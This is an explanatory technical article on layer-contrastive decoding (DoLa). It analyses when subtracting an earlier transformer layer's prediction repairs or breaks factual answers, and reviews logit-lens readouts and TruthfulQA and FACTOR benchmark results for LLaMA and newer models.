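# What layer-contrastive decoding shows about late transformer layers and factual accuracy

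## The two claims, and how a layer's prediction is read

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text so far through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's LLaMA-7B) and turn the last layer's result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Layer-contrastive decoding changes that last step by subtracting the prediction an earlier layer would have made from the final layer's prediction, then picking the token with the largest difference. The best-known version is DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers). Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) reported that it raised LLaMA models' scores on tests of factual accuracy without retraining.

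Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) took what looks like the opposite approach in *Overthinking the Truth*. When they gave models classification tasks prefaced by wrongly labelled examples, stopping the computation partway gave more correct answers than running it to the end.

These results are hard to reconcile. If late layers add facts, stopping before them should reduce accuracy. If late layers instead replace correct answers with wrong ones, subtracting an earlier layer's prediction should reduce accuracy further, because the subtraction favors the token whose score rose most between the two layers, which would be the wrong one.

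Chuang and colleagues explain their result with the late-addition claim, that late layers move predictions towards the factually correct answer. Their example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability at every depth, presumably because it is a plausible continuation, while the probability of "Olympia" rises through the higher layers, which they say "inject more factual knowledge". They also cite earlier findings that lower layers carry grammatical information such as parts of speech and higher layers carry more of the meaning.

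The evidence for this claim is weaker than it may appear. It comes from LLaMA-7B's answer to a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. At each token, the test measured how far the predictions of earlier layers were from the final one. The distance stayed large into the top layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but it fell almost to zero from the middle layers onward for function words and words copied from the question. So the model was still changing its prediction in the late layers when it needed a fact. But the distance doesn't show whether those changes made the prediction more accurate, because a late switch from the right name to a wrong one would give the same reading.

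Halawi and colleagues make the late-overwriting claim, that an earlier layer favours the correct answer and late layers replace it with a wrong one. They call this "overthinking". In their tests, accuracy is similar with correct and false examples in the prompt up to a "critical layer", after which accuracy with false examples falls. They conjecture that the model represents the right answer internally but imitates the wrong one.

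Neither claim has replaced the other. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, repeats DoLa's rationale that late layers add factual knowledge. It also describes VaLiD, a method for models that take images as input, which is based on the finding that visual features in early layers often become distorted before they reach the output.

### From a layer's state to a prediction

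At each position in the text the model keeps a long vector of numbers, its state. A layer does not replace this state. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state going into layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the output head rescales the state (normalisation, written as LayerNorm in the formulas below) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

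Most papers use the logarithms of these probabilities, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Logarithms also make it easy to compare two candidate answers by their margin, the difference between their log-probabilities. If a layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.6 and "Olympia" 0.3, the margin of "Olympia" over "Seattle" is ln(0.3/0.6), or about −0.69. A positive margin would mean that "Olympia" was more probable.

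To get a prediction out of an intermediate layer, the cheapest trick is to apply the output head there, as if the model had ended. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this in 2020 under the name "logit lens"; others call it early exit, and "early readout" covers both. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out exactly what it leaves out. The model's real output, written from the standpoint of layer $\ell$, is

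$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U$$

and the early readout is

$$\text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The only difference is the sum, so an early readout sets every remaining layer's contribution to zero.

Under the late-addition claim, the correct answer's margin over its rival rises through the late layers. Under the late-overwriting claim, that margin is positive at some intermediate layer and negative at the final layer. Both claims could be true of the same model on different prompts.

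### Why an early readout can misreport a layer

Training fits the output head to the final state. Nothing in training rewards sensible output when a researcher applies the head to an earlier layer, such as layer 12, and how well this works depends heavily on the model. On GPT-2, the readouts settle towards the final answer fairly steadily. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top token was often just the most recent input token.

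The layers' readouts are also biased, in the statistical sense. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts at each layer and compared these averages with the final layer's. The difference was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger.

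Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why an early readout can be wrong. First, the later layers' updates need not average out to zero, so the model may rely on their typical sum as a constant, which the early readout leaves out. Second, different layers may represent the same feature differently, which is called drift, so a head fitted to the last layer can misread the others. Chuang and colleagues defend early readouts by arguing that the additive design makes states evolve gradually. Belrose and colleagues' finding that the statistics of the states often change sharply at the final layer counts against that defence, though their example is Pythia 12B, not LLaMA.

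If the earlier layer's readout overrates certain tokens on every prompt, layer contrast subtracts that readout and so lowers those tokens' scores on every prompt, whatever the facts are. Any resulting gain in accuracy would be little evidence of when knowledge arrives. The readout also differs between papers. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025), which trains a small classifier to spot false answers from their scores at every layer, skips the final normalisation when reading the layers. This at least changes how peaked the resulting probabilities are.

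The tuned lens is Belrose and colleagues' repair. For each layer they learn a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ that convert its state into something closer to what the head expects:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U$$

The model stays frozen while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the lens's distribution and the final layer's. The corrected readouts had much less bias and predicted text better than the raw ones in every model family tested.

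The tuned lens is trained to match the final layer's output, not the truth. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not push the lens to learn things the model had not. The choice also limits what a surprising reading can show, because a lens that puts the correct answer first when the final layer doesn't has failed to match its target on that prompt. The later layers may have added information that the intermediate state lacked, or the prompt may be unlike the lens's training text. Still, the tuned lens recovered Halawi and colleagues' early peak in accuracy on three models from families where the raw readout is unreliable, so the peak is probably not just an artefact of an output head that fits intermediate layers badly.

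### Three questions that need different evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from running three questions together.

A layer's readout is accurate when it puts the correct answer first, so its accuracy can be measured by counting correct answers. But a readout can be right because of bias. One that leans towards "no" on every prompt will be right whenever the answer is "no". Halawi and colleagues guard against this in two-way tasks by checking whether the correct label's probability exceeds that label's own median over the dataset.

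A layer's state may contain the answer even when a poor readout fails to show it. On one sample text, the raw readout of GPT-Neo-2.7B gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens produced sensible predictions from the same states. This is a problem for the late-addition claim. If the probability of "Olympia" rises only near the top, the late layers may have retrieved the fact, or they may have rearranged a fact retrieved much earlier into a form the head can use. A trained probe such as the tuned lens, however, can pick up on features that the model itself never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by erasing the directions in the state that mattered most to the lens and measuring how the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions with the most influence on the lens also tended to have the most influence on the model (a rank correlation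 of 0.89).

If the early readout is right and the final one is wrong, the later layers caused the error in a narrow arithmetic sense, because the final output is the early state plus their updates. "Overwriting the truth" is a stronger claim. The late layers might have copied a false label from the prompt, or they might have removed a bias that happened to favour the correct answer, in which case no knowledge was lost. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to disable particular late components and leave the rest running, as Halawi and colleagues also did.

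A benchmark gain from layer contrast shows that the difference between two readouts ranks answers better than the final readout alone, but it doesn't directly answer any of the three questions.

### The benchmarks and their scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is one of two tests that recur throughout this literature. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely in the training text. To select for these errors, they tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. They kept 437 and used that experience to write 380 more.

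In their tests, larger models generally did worse, though they would be expected to do better on a test of plain knowledge. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later note from the benchmark's creators, reports that this trend has since reversed and that the most capable models now often score highest. A higher TruthfulQA score therefore means that a model is less prone to popular errors, which need not require retrieving any additional fact.

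FACTOR is closer to a test of recall. To build it, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, took passages from Wikipedia and news articles, kept one sentence from each as the true continuation, and had InstructGPT write false variants with small edits. In one example, a variant changes the year a judge took office from 1985 to 1987. The model being tested sees the preceding text and scores four continuations, one true and three false, so guessing gives 25%. The benchmark has 2,994 examples from Wikipedia and 1,036 from news. In a hand-checked sample from the Wikipedia set, about one in eight false variants was not self-consistent, so a model could reject those without knowing the fact.

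The benchmarks score answers differently. FACTOR averages the log-probability over a continuation's tokens. TruthfulQA adds it up:

$$s(a) = \sum_j \log p(a_j \mid \text{question},\, a_{<j})$$

A sum can only fall as an answer gets longer, so this score favors short answers. Sun's plots of the score at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct show the effect. Through the lower half of the network, each answer's score is flat, at a level set mostly by its length. In the clearest of the three questions plotted, true answers then gain 6 to 8 units per layer over the last layers, while false ones gain 2 to 4. This pattern matches the late-addition claim, but three questions can't show how common it is. Even in this question, a four-token false answer still has the highest score at the final layer.

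TruthfulQA yields three multiple-choice scores. Each question has several true reference answers, one of them marked as best, and several false ones.

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best answer scores above every false answer.
- MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability, $\sum_{\text{true}} e^{s(a)} \big/ \sum_{\text{all}} e^{s(a)}$, averaged over questions.
- MC3 is the fraction of true answers that score above every false answer, averaged over questions.

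Suppose a question's true answers score −8, −11 and −14, with −11 marked as best, and its false answers score −10 and −13. MC1 is 0 because −11 is lower than −10. MC3 is one third because only −8 is higher than both false answers' scores. MC2 is 0.88.

The wording above is Sun's, and papers differ on how they define MC3. *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) defines it as the share of questions on which every true answer scores higher than every false one, while *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024), like Sun, describes an average percentage of true answers. Published results rule out the stricter definition, at least for DoLa. Under that definition, the best answer would also have to score higher than every false one, so MC3 could never exceed MC1, but Chuang and colleagues report an MC1 of 28.9 and an MC3 of 34.8 for LLaMA-13B with DoLa. *Quantized but Deceptive* and *Truth-Aware Context Selection*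 also describe MC2 as a share of questions, whereas Lin and colleagues defined the original multiple-choice score as a share of probability.

MC2 needs extra care with layer contrast because it depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order. Halving every score in the example leaves MC1 and MC3 unchanged but lowers MC2 from 0.88 to 0.74. On a question where the false answers score higher, the same halving would usually raise MC2. Sun had to multiply his classifier's scores by 300 before computing MC2, which had no effect on the other two metrics. Subtracting one layer's log-probabilities from another's also changes the spread, so a rise in MC2 without a matching rise in MC1 or MC3 is weak evidence that the model has become more likely to score true answers above false ones.

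## Which errors subtracting an earlier layer can repair

DoLa scores a token by how much its probability grew between an earlier layer and the final one. It can therefore correct a wrong answer only if the right answer was already gaining on it over those layers. If the earlier layer ranked the right answer higher and later layers reversed that order, the subtraction makes the error worse, so a benchmark gain can't come from recovering such answers.

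### How DoLa chooses a token

Chuang and colleagues took the idea for DoLa from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to make long generated texts less repetitive. Li and colleagues subtracted a small model's log-probabilities (OPT-125M) from a large model's (OPT-13B). DoLa replaces the small model with predictions read from an earlier layer of the large one.

The procedure starts with a set of candidate layers. Chuang and colleagues split LLaMA-7B's layers into a lower half (0 to 15) and an upper half (16 to 31), where layer 0 is the word embedding, before any layer has run. They split LLaMA-65B's 80 layers into four ranges of 20. They kept only even-numbered layers to save computation, so the list for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA in Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* is the even numbers from 16 to 30. They tried each range on validation questions and kept the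 one that scored best, which was the top range for TruthfulQA and the bottom range for FACTOR.

At each token, DoLa takes an early readout of every candidate layer and picks the layer whose prediction is furthest from the final layer's. This becomes the comparison layer. The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $A = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

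$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{A(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{A(x)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two layers' distributions is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), if they have no token in common. The version of DoLa in Hugging Face's library measures in the opposite direction, from the average of the two distributions to each one. This removes the upper limit and gives extra weight to tokens that have almost no probability in one of the layers.

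Chuang and colleagues chose the layer whose prediction was most distant from the final layer's, because a large change after that layer leaves more room for the model to have added facts. However, a change that makes the prediction worse can produce the same distance.

Next, the plausibility threshold removes unlikely tokens. With $q_N$ for the final layer's probabilities, a token $x$ stays in the running only if

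$$q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_y q_N(y), \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

With $q_M$ for the comparison layer's probabilities, each remaining token gets the score

$$F(x) = \ln q_N(x) - \ln q_M(x) = \ln\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

and DoLa outputs the token with the highest score.

Without the threshold, this would often produce nonsense. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8\times10^{-14}$ under the small one. The score depends only on the ratio, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. The threshold also prevents worse continuations from beating easy tokens. After "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was close to zero and worse continuations scored higher.

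When generating text with DoLa, Chuang and colleagues also lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, because the method otherwise tends to repeat itself in long answers. This penalty can change an answer by itself. The results below are only about the subtraction.

### The repair condition

Suppose the final layer's most probable token is a wrong answer $w$, and $c$ is the correct answer. The final margin is

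$$m_N = \ln q_N(c) - \ln q_N(w)$$

which is negative, because $w$ wins. The comparison margin $m_M$ is the same quantity at the comparison layer. The contrast margin is the DoLa score of $c$ minus the DoLa score of $w$:

$$F(c)-F(w) = \big[\ln q_N(c)-\ln q_M(c)\big]-\big[\ln q_N(w)-\ln q_M(w)\big] = m_N - m_M$$

For $c$ to win, this must be positive, so $m_M < m_N < 0$. The comparison layer must therefore also favour the wrong answer, by a larger margin than the final layer does.

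In that situation the late layers moved the margin towards the correct answer, but not far enough for it to score higher than the wrong one. The subtraction repairs only these incomplete late corrections.

If the comparison layer favours $c$, then $m_M$ is positive, and subtracting it makes an already negative margin more negative, leaving the overwritten answer further behind. If the comparison layer favours $w$, but by less than the final layer does, the subtraction shrinks the wrong answer's lead without removing it.

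The result for two candidates also holds for a full vocabulary. Since $w$ is the final layer's top token, it always passes the threshold, so DoLa can't output $c$ unless $c$ outscores $w$ after the subtraction.

The same algebra covers questions that the final layer gets right, where $m_N$ is positive. Subtraction makes $w$ overtake $c$ if $m_M > m_N$, meaning that the correct answer's margin was larger at the comparison layer than at the final layer. In these cases, called breakages, the late layers shrank the margin without causing an error, and the subtraction then causes one.

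The Washington State example meets the repair condition because "Olympia" gains on "Seattle" and therefore has the larger ratio. If "Olympia" had led at layer 20 and then lost to "Seattle", "Seattle" would have the larger ratio, and subtracting layer 20 would not repair the error.

Because $m_M$ comes from an early readout, a repair shows only that the correct answer's measured margin rose between the two layers. The rise may come from bias in that readout rather than from the late layers retrieving a fact.

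### Four worked cases

The probabilities below are invented. In each case, the rest of the final layer's probability is spread over tokens that fail the threshold.

| Case | Final layer | Comparison layer | Final margin | Comparison margin | Contrast margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | w 0.50, c 0.30 | w 0.55, c 0.05 | −0.51 | −2.40 | +1.89 |
| Overwriting made worse | w 0.50, c 0.30 | w 0.20, c 0.50 | −0.51 | +0.92 | −1.43 |
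| Correct answer broken | c 0.60, w 0.30 | c 0.70, w 0.05 | +0.69 | +2.64 | −1.95 |
| Flat comparison layer | w 0.50, c 0.30 | w 0.00001, c 0.00001 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |

In the repaired case, the correct answer's probability rises sixfold between the earlier layer and the final layer, from 0.05 to 0.30, while the wrong answer's falls from 0.55 to 0.50. DoLa therefore picks the correct answer, even though it is still less probable than the wrong one at the final layer.

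The overwritten answer has the same final probabilities as the repaired one, so the two can't be told apart from the model's ordinary output. But here the wrong answer is the one that gained probability, from 0.20 to 0.50, and its lead nearly triples. The broken answer reverses the repair: the final layer favors the correct answer two to one, but the wrong answer's probability grew sixfold while the correct answer's shrank slightly.

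A comparison layer with a flat distribution gives every token the same probability, so subtracting it lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues note the same effect when contrasting two models, where a small model with a uniform distribution leaves the large model's ranking unchanged. In practice, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found nearly flat early readouts when they ran DoLa on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Part of the reason may be that Hugging Face's code, which they used for the generation tests, multiplies intermediate states by the output matrix $W_U$ without normalising them first.

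DoLa's rule for choosing a layer does little to separate these cases. If we treat all the leftover probability as one extra token, the divergence between the two layers is about 0.07 for the repair and 0.05 for the overwritten answer. A flat layer diverges from a confident final prediction by almost the maximum of 0.69. So if a candidate layer is flat, the rule will tend to pick it, and then the subtraction does nothing.

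The correct answer can also overtake $w$ and still not be chosen. Suppose that in the repair case a third token, also wrong, had a final probability of 0.06 and a comparison probability of 0.001. It would pass the threshold of 0.05, and its sixtyfold growth exceeds the correct answer's sixfold growth, so DoLa would replace one error with another.

Some methods multiply the comparison layer's log-probabilities by a weight $\lambda$ before subtracting them, so the contrast margin becomes $m_N - \lambda m_M$. Yu and colleagues do this in PruneCD, which replaces the early readout with the prediction the same model makes without a few of its middle layers. They use weights of 0.1 to 0.3 on most question-answering tasks and 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA.

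A small weight makes repairs harder. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a final margin of −0.51 needs a comparison margin below −5.1, which means the comparison prediction must make the wrong answer more than 165 times as probable as the correct one. A weight above 1 loosens the condition a little. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the comparison margin only has to be below −0.34, so the method can repair some errors where the correct answer's margin fell between the comparison layer and the final layer. But no positive weight can repair an error when the comparison prediction favoured the correct answer, because subtracting a positive $m_M$ always lowers the result. That would require a negative weight, which adds the earlier prediction instead of subtracting it.

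### How far the threshold lets the subtraction reach

The plausibility threshold puts a hard limit on both repairs and breakages. Say the final layer gives its top token a probability $p$. All other tokens together have $1-p$, so no single one can have more than that, and a rival needs at least $\alpha p$ to stay in the running. If $1-p < \alpha p$, there are no rivals left. Rearranging gives

$$p > \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

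With α at 0.1, this threshold is about 0.909. Above it, DoLa always outputs the same token as ordinary greedy decoding, whatever the comparison layer predicts. If the final layer gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.95, subtraction can't correct it. Subtraction also can't change the ending of "unicorn", because the final layer's probability for it is above the threshold too.

The practical limit is usually lower, because the remaining probability is rarely all on one token. If the top token has a probability of 0.70, DoLa can replace it only with a token that has at least 0.07. If the other 0.30 is spread over ten tokens at 0.03 each, none of them meets that threshold, so DoLa can't change the output.

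Subtracting an earlier layer can repair an error only if the final layer gives the correct answer at least a tenth of the wrong answer's probability, so the final margin of a repairable error lies between ln 0.1, or −2.30, and 0. Similarly, the subtraction can break a correct answer only if some rival has at least a tenth of that answer's final probability.

Lowering α raises the bound, to 0.990 at α = 0.01, so the subtraction can repair more of the model's confident errors but can also break more of its confident correct answers. A lower α also admits more tokens whose ratio is large only because both probabilities are tiny.

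### What the condition leaves open

Whether subtraction repairs an error depends only on the margins at the earlier layer and the final layer, not on the layers between them. Suppose the correct answer's margin is −2.4 at layer 16, +0.5 at layer 24 and −0.5 at the final layer. Subtracting layer 16 gives +1.9 and repairs the error, while subtracting layer 24 gives −1.0 and makes it worse. The error counts as an incomplete late correction when measured from layer 16 and as overwriting when measured from layer 24. A successful repair is therefore compatible with the late-overwriting claim, as long as the overwriting happened after the comparison layer.

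DoLa tends to choose a layer far below the final one, which leaves many layers in which this can happen. Yu and colleagues checked which layer it chose for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. It always chose layer 16 when the candidates came from the upper half of the network, and layer 0 when they came from the lower half. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, report a similar result for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, where DoLa chose layer 16, halfway through the network, in over 80% of cases.

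In LLaMA models, the layer 0 state holds only the most recent token, so its readout can't depend on the question. If DoLa repairs an error by subtracting layer 0, the correct answer became more likely relative to the wrong one somewhere between layer 0 and the final layer, so the repair is hardly evidence about late layers in particular.

Chuang and colleagues intended the choice of layer to vary by token, and with a wider range of candidates it does. They ran LLaMA-7B over about 3,250 examples from a dataset of labelled names and recorded which even-numbered layer's predictions differed most from the final layer's. This was layer 0 for about 76% of tokens outside names but only 36% of tokens in names, where layer 30 accounted for another 25%. The model was reading existing text, not writing its own, so it may sometimes have been predicting an ordinary word where the text had a name, or the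 reverse. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the collapse onto one layer comes partly from restricting the candidates to half the network.

At a single position, the algebra still holds when the comparison layer varies, because $c$ and $w$ are always compared against the same layer. Scores for answers of several tokens are harder to interpret, because the total subtracts a sum of log-probabilities that may come from layer 16 at one token and layer 28 at the next. For the subtraction to correct the error, the wrong answer must still lead by more in that sum than in the final layer's, but there may be no single layer that favoured it.

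Multiple-choice benchmarks score an answer by summing its tokens' scores, and the condition carries over to these sums only if nothing else changes the token scores. The threshold does change them. A score of −∞ would make a whole answer impossible because of one unlikely token, so for TruthfulQA and FACTOR Chuang and colleagues substitute −1000, which still outweighs any ordinary difference between answers. Suppose a false answer's three tokens have final log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1 and −3.5, while a true answer's are all −1.5. The false answer leads with a total of −3.7 against −4.5. But if its last token falls below the threshold, its total drops to about −1000, and the true answer wins almost regardless of what the comparison layer predicted, even if the late layers corrected nothing.

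The other complication is that DoLa, in its standard form, uses a softmax to turn the scores back into probabilities, which subtracts the same constant from every token's score at a given position. The constant cancels when $c$ and $w$ are single tokens competing at one position. But two longer answers put the model in different contexts after the first token where they differ, so their constants differ and the contrast total no longer equals the final total minus the comparison total.

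For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and only there, Chuang and colleagues leave the softmax out because the scores were better without it. The algebra then holds again for answers with no truncated tokens, but a flat comparison layer stops being neutral. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it gives each token a log-probability of $-\ln V$, so subtracting it adds $\ln V$ for every token in the answer:

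$$\sum_j F(a_j) = \sum_j \ln q_N(a_j) + n \ln V$$

where $n$ is the answer's length. For a vocabulary of 32,000 the bonus is about 10.4 per token. An answer two tokens longer than its rival gains nearly 21 points on it, which is enough to reverse many rankings without any fact being involved. FACTOR scores carry no such bonus, because Chuang and colleagues keep the softmax there and it removes the constant.

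Length is unlikely to explain much of DoLa's MC1 gain, since LLaMA-7B scored 31.9 with the softmax and 32.2 without it. But removing the softmax raised its MC2 score from 52.2 to 63.8, so a large part of the MC2 gain depends on leaving the softmax out.

### What a net gain counts

When a question has two possible answers, both above the threshold, there are six ways to order the final margin, the comparison margin and zero, ignoring ties. The last column of this table divides 100 imaginary questions among these six orderings.

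| Comparison layer | Final layer | Change in the margin | Layer contrast | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | rises | right (repair) | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | falls | wrong | 10 |
| right | wrong | falls (overwriting) | wrong | 30 |
| wrong | right | rises (completed correction) | right | 20 |
| right | right | rises | right | 26 |
| right | right | falls | wrong (breakage) | 4 |

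The final layer answers 50 questions correctly and layer contrast answers 56. The gain of six is the ten repairs minus the four breakages. The number of overwritten answers, here 30, doesn't affect the gain, because they are wrong both before and after the subtraction. The completed corrections are the clearest cases of late layers doing what the late-addition claim describes, but they don't affect the gain either, because the final layer already answers them correctly.

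A small gain in total score can also come with many changes in individual answers. Sakai and colleagues compared DoLa on LLaMA-33B with a variant that differs only in how it picks the comparison layer. The variant picks the layer whose attention (the weights that a layer puts on earlier tokens) is spread most widely. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, scored by MC1, DoLa alone was right on 111 and the variant alone was right on 87. Their totals therefore differ by only 24 questions, even though one method was right and the other wrong on 198. This shows how sensitive individual answers are to the choice of layer. Because both methods contrast layers, the counts don't show how many answers DoLa repairs or breaks relative to ordinary decoding.

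The balance also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Without DoLa, the LLaMA models get only about 26 to 32% of TruthfulQA questions right by the MC1 metric, so there are at least twice as many answers to fix as to break. A method that fixed 10% of wrong answers and broke 10% of right ones would therefore still raise accuracy. On 100 questions with 30 right at the start, it would fix seven answers and break three, a gain of four points.

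In the table's example, the comparison layer alone answers 60 questions correctly, compared with 50 for the final layer and 56 for layer contrast. Its lead over the final layer is the 30 overwritten answers minus the 20 completed corrections, while the gain from layer contrast comes entirely from the repairs and breakages. No question counts toward both differences. So a gain like the one Chuang and colleagues reported and an early peak in accuracy like the one Halawi and colleagues found could both occur in the same model, on the same questions and at the same layer.

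## Benchmark results: where layer contrast raises factual accuracy

DoLa raised scores on most of the benchmarks that Chuang and colleagues tried. Their main results, from 2023, are for the first LLaMA models, which have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters and are now several generations old. These results are the best evidence for the late-addition claim, because subtracting the comparison layer's predictions can correct an error only if the correct answer gained on the wrong one between that layer and the final layer. If the comparison layer is late in the network, a large net gain in accuracy suggests that late layers often move predictions toward the correct answer.

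### Written answers

In Chuang and colleagues' main result, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. The test was the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, in which the model writes its own answer and a GPT-3 model fine-tuned as a judge rates it for truth and informativeness. Both ratings matter because "I have no comment" counts as true but gives the reader no information.

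The table below splits the answers by the two ratings, with figures derived from the published totals by subtraction. Each cell gives the percentage under ordinary decoding, then under DoLa.

| Model | True and informative | False but informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 69.4 → 57.5 | 3.5 → 1.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.2 → 50.3 | 6.4 → 4.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 37.3 → 43.3 | 30.8 → 7.3 |
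| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 49.7 → 45.5 | 15.4 → 5.1 |

On the two smaller models, DoLa mostly replaced false answers with true ones, as the late-addition claim predicts. The 33B model has the largest gain, but much of it came from answering questions the model had previously declined. It replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions under ordinary decoding and to only 8.2% under DoLa. Some of the new answers were true and some were false, so false answers became more common and the overall truth rating fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. For example, the model declined to comment on the effects of red shoes under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it replied that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

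DoLa did correct some of the 33B model's errors. For example, it changed the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed from July 4, 1776 to the correct date, August 2. Among informative answers, the share that were true rose on all four models, from 28% to 42% at 7B, 35% to 47% at 13B, 46% to 53% at 33B and 41% to 52% at 65B. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger models answered more questions under DoLa, but it favours DoLa even where fewer refusals had inflated the headline gain.

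The effect also appeared outside LLaMA. On MosaicML's MPT-7B, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 26.6% to 46.0%.

Nobody can now repeat these measurements exactly because OpenAI has discontinued the GPT-3 models on which the judge was built. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead, Yu and colleagues use fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models, and *Quantized but Deceptive* uses GPT-4o. The combined score has also changed. Chuang and colleagues' figures are consistent with the share of answers that are both true and informative, whereas *Listen to the Layers* multiplies the overall percentage of true answers by the overall percentage of informative ones. That method would have reduced DoLa's original gains from 12 to 17 points to 9 to 12 points.

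### Multiple-choice answers

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version doesn't require a judge or use DoLa's repetition penalty. Sakai and colleagues reran this test in 2026, using 8-bit weights for the 33B and 65B models to save memory and adding newer models such as Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The table lists ordinary decoding first and DoLa second.

| Model | Test | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
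| LLaMA-7B | original | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | rerun | 25.3 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 56.5 | 20.6 → 30.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | original | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | rerun | 28.3 → 30.5 | 42.7 → 59.0 | 22.4 → 32.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | original | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | rerun | 30.4 → 32.0 | 47.1 → 57.7 | 24.6 → 33.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | original | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
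| LLaMA-65B | rerun | 30.8 → 33.3 | 46.5 → 58.7 | 24.8 → 32.7 |
| Gemma-7B | rerun | 31.5 → 36.8 | 47.5 → 57.7 | 24.6 → 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | rerun | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 | 25.6 → 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rerun | 31.6 → 35.6 | 49.1 → 57.4 | 26.3 → 30.6 |

In the original test, MC1 changed little for models larger than 7B. Out of 817 questions, the 13B model answered about five more correctly, the 33B model about ten fewer and the 65B model about two more. Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop at 33B to MC1 being a "winner takes all" score that fluctuates more than the others, which is reasonable but applies equally to the small rises at 13B and 65B.

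On LLaMA-33B, DoLa and one of Sakai and colleagues' variants disagreed about 198 questions. If DoLa flipped that many answers relative to ordinary decoding, and each flip was equally likely to help or hurt, chance alone would typically change the score by about 14 questions, or 1.7 points. None of the original MC1 changes above 7B is that large. The rerun's gains at 13B, 33B and 65B are between 1.6 and 2.5 points, so none would be convincing alone. However, all ten models in the rerun gained, including Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2, which gained 5 to 7 points each. These aren't ten independent tests, because the models all answered the same questions, but chance is a poor explanation for all ten gains together.

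In the original test, the other two scores rose much more, MC2 by 13 to 23 points and MC3 by 10 to 14. MC2 depends on how spread out the scores are, so the rise in MC3 is better evidence that DoLa changed the ranking. At 13B, MC3 rose by 14 points while MC1 rose by only 0.6. Since MC1 counts only the answer marked as best, nearly all of the MC3 gain must have come from other true answers overtaking false ones. This counts in DoLa's favour, but it doesn't mean the model got many more questions right by the strictest measure.

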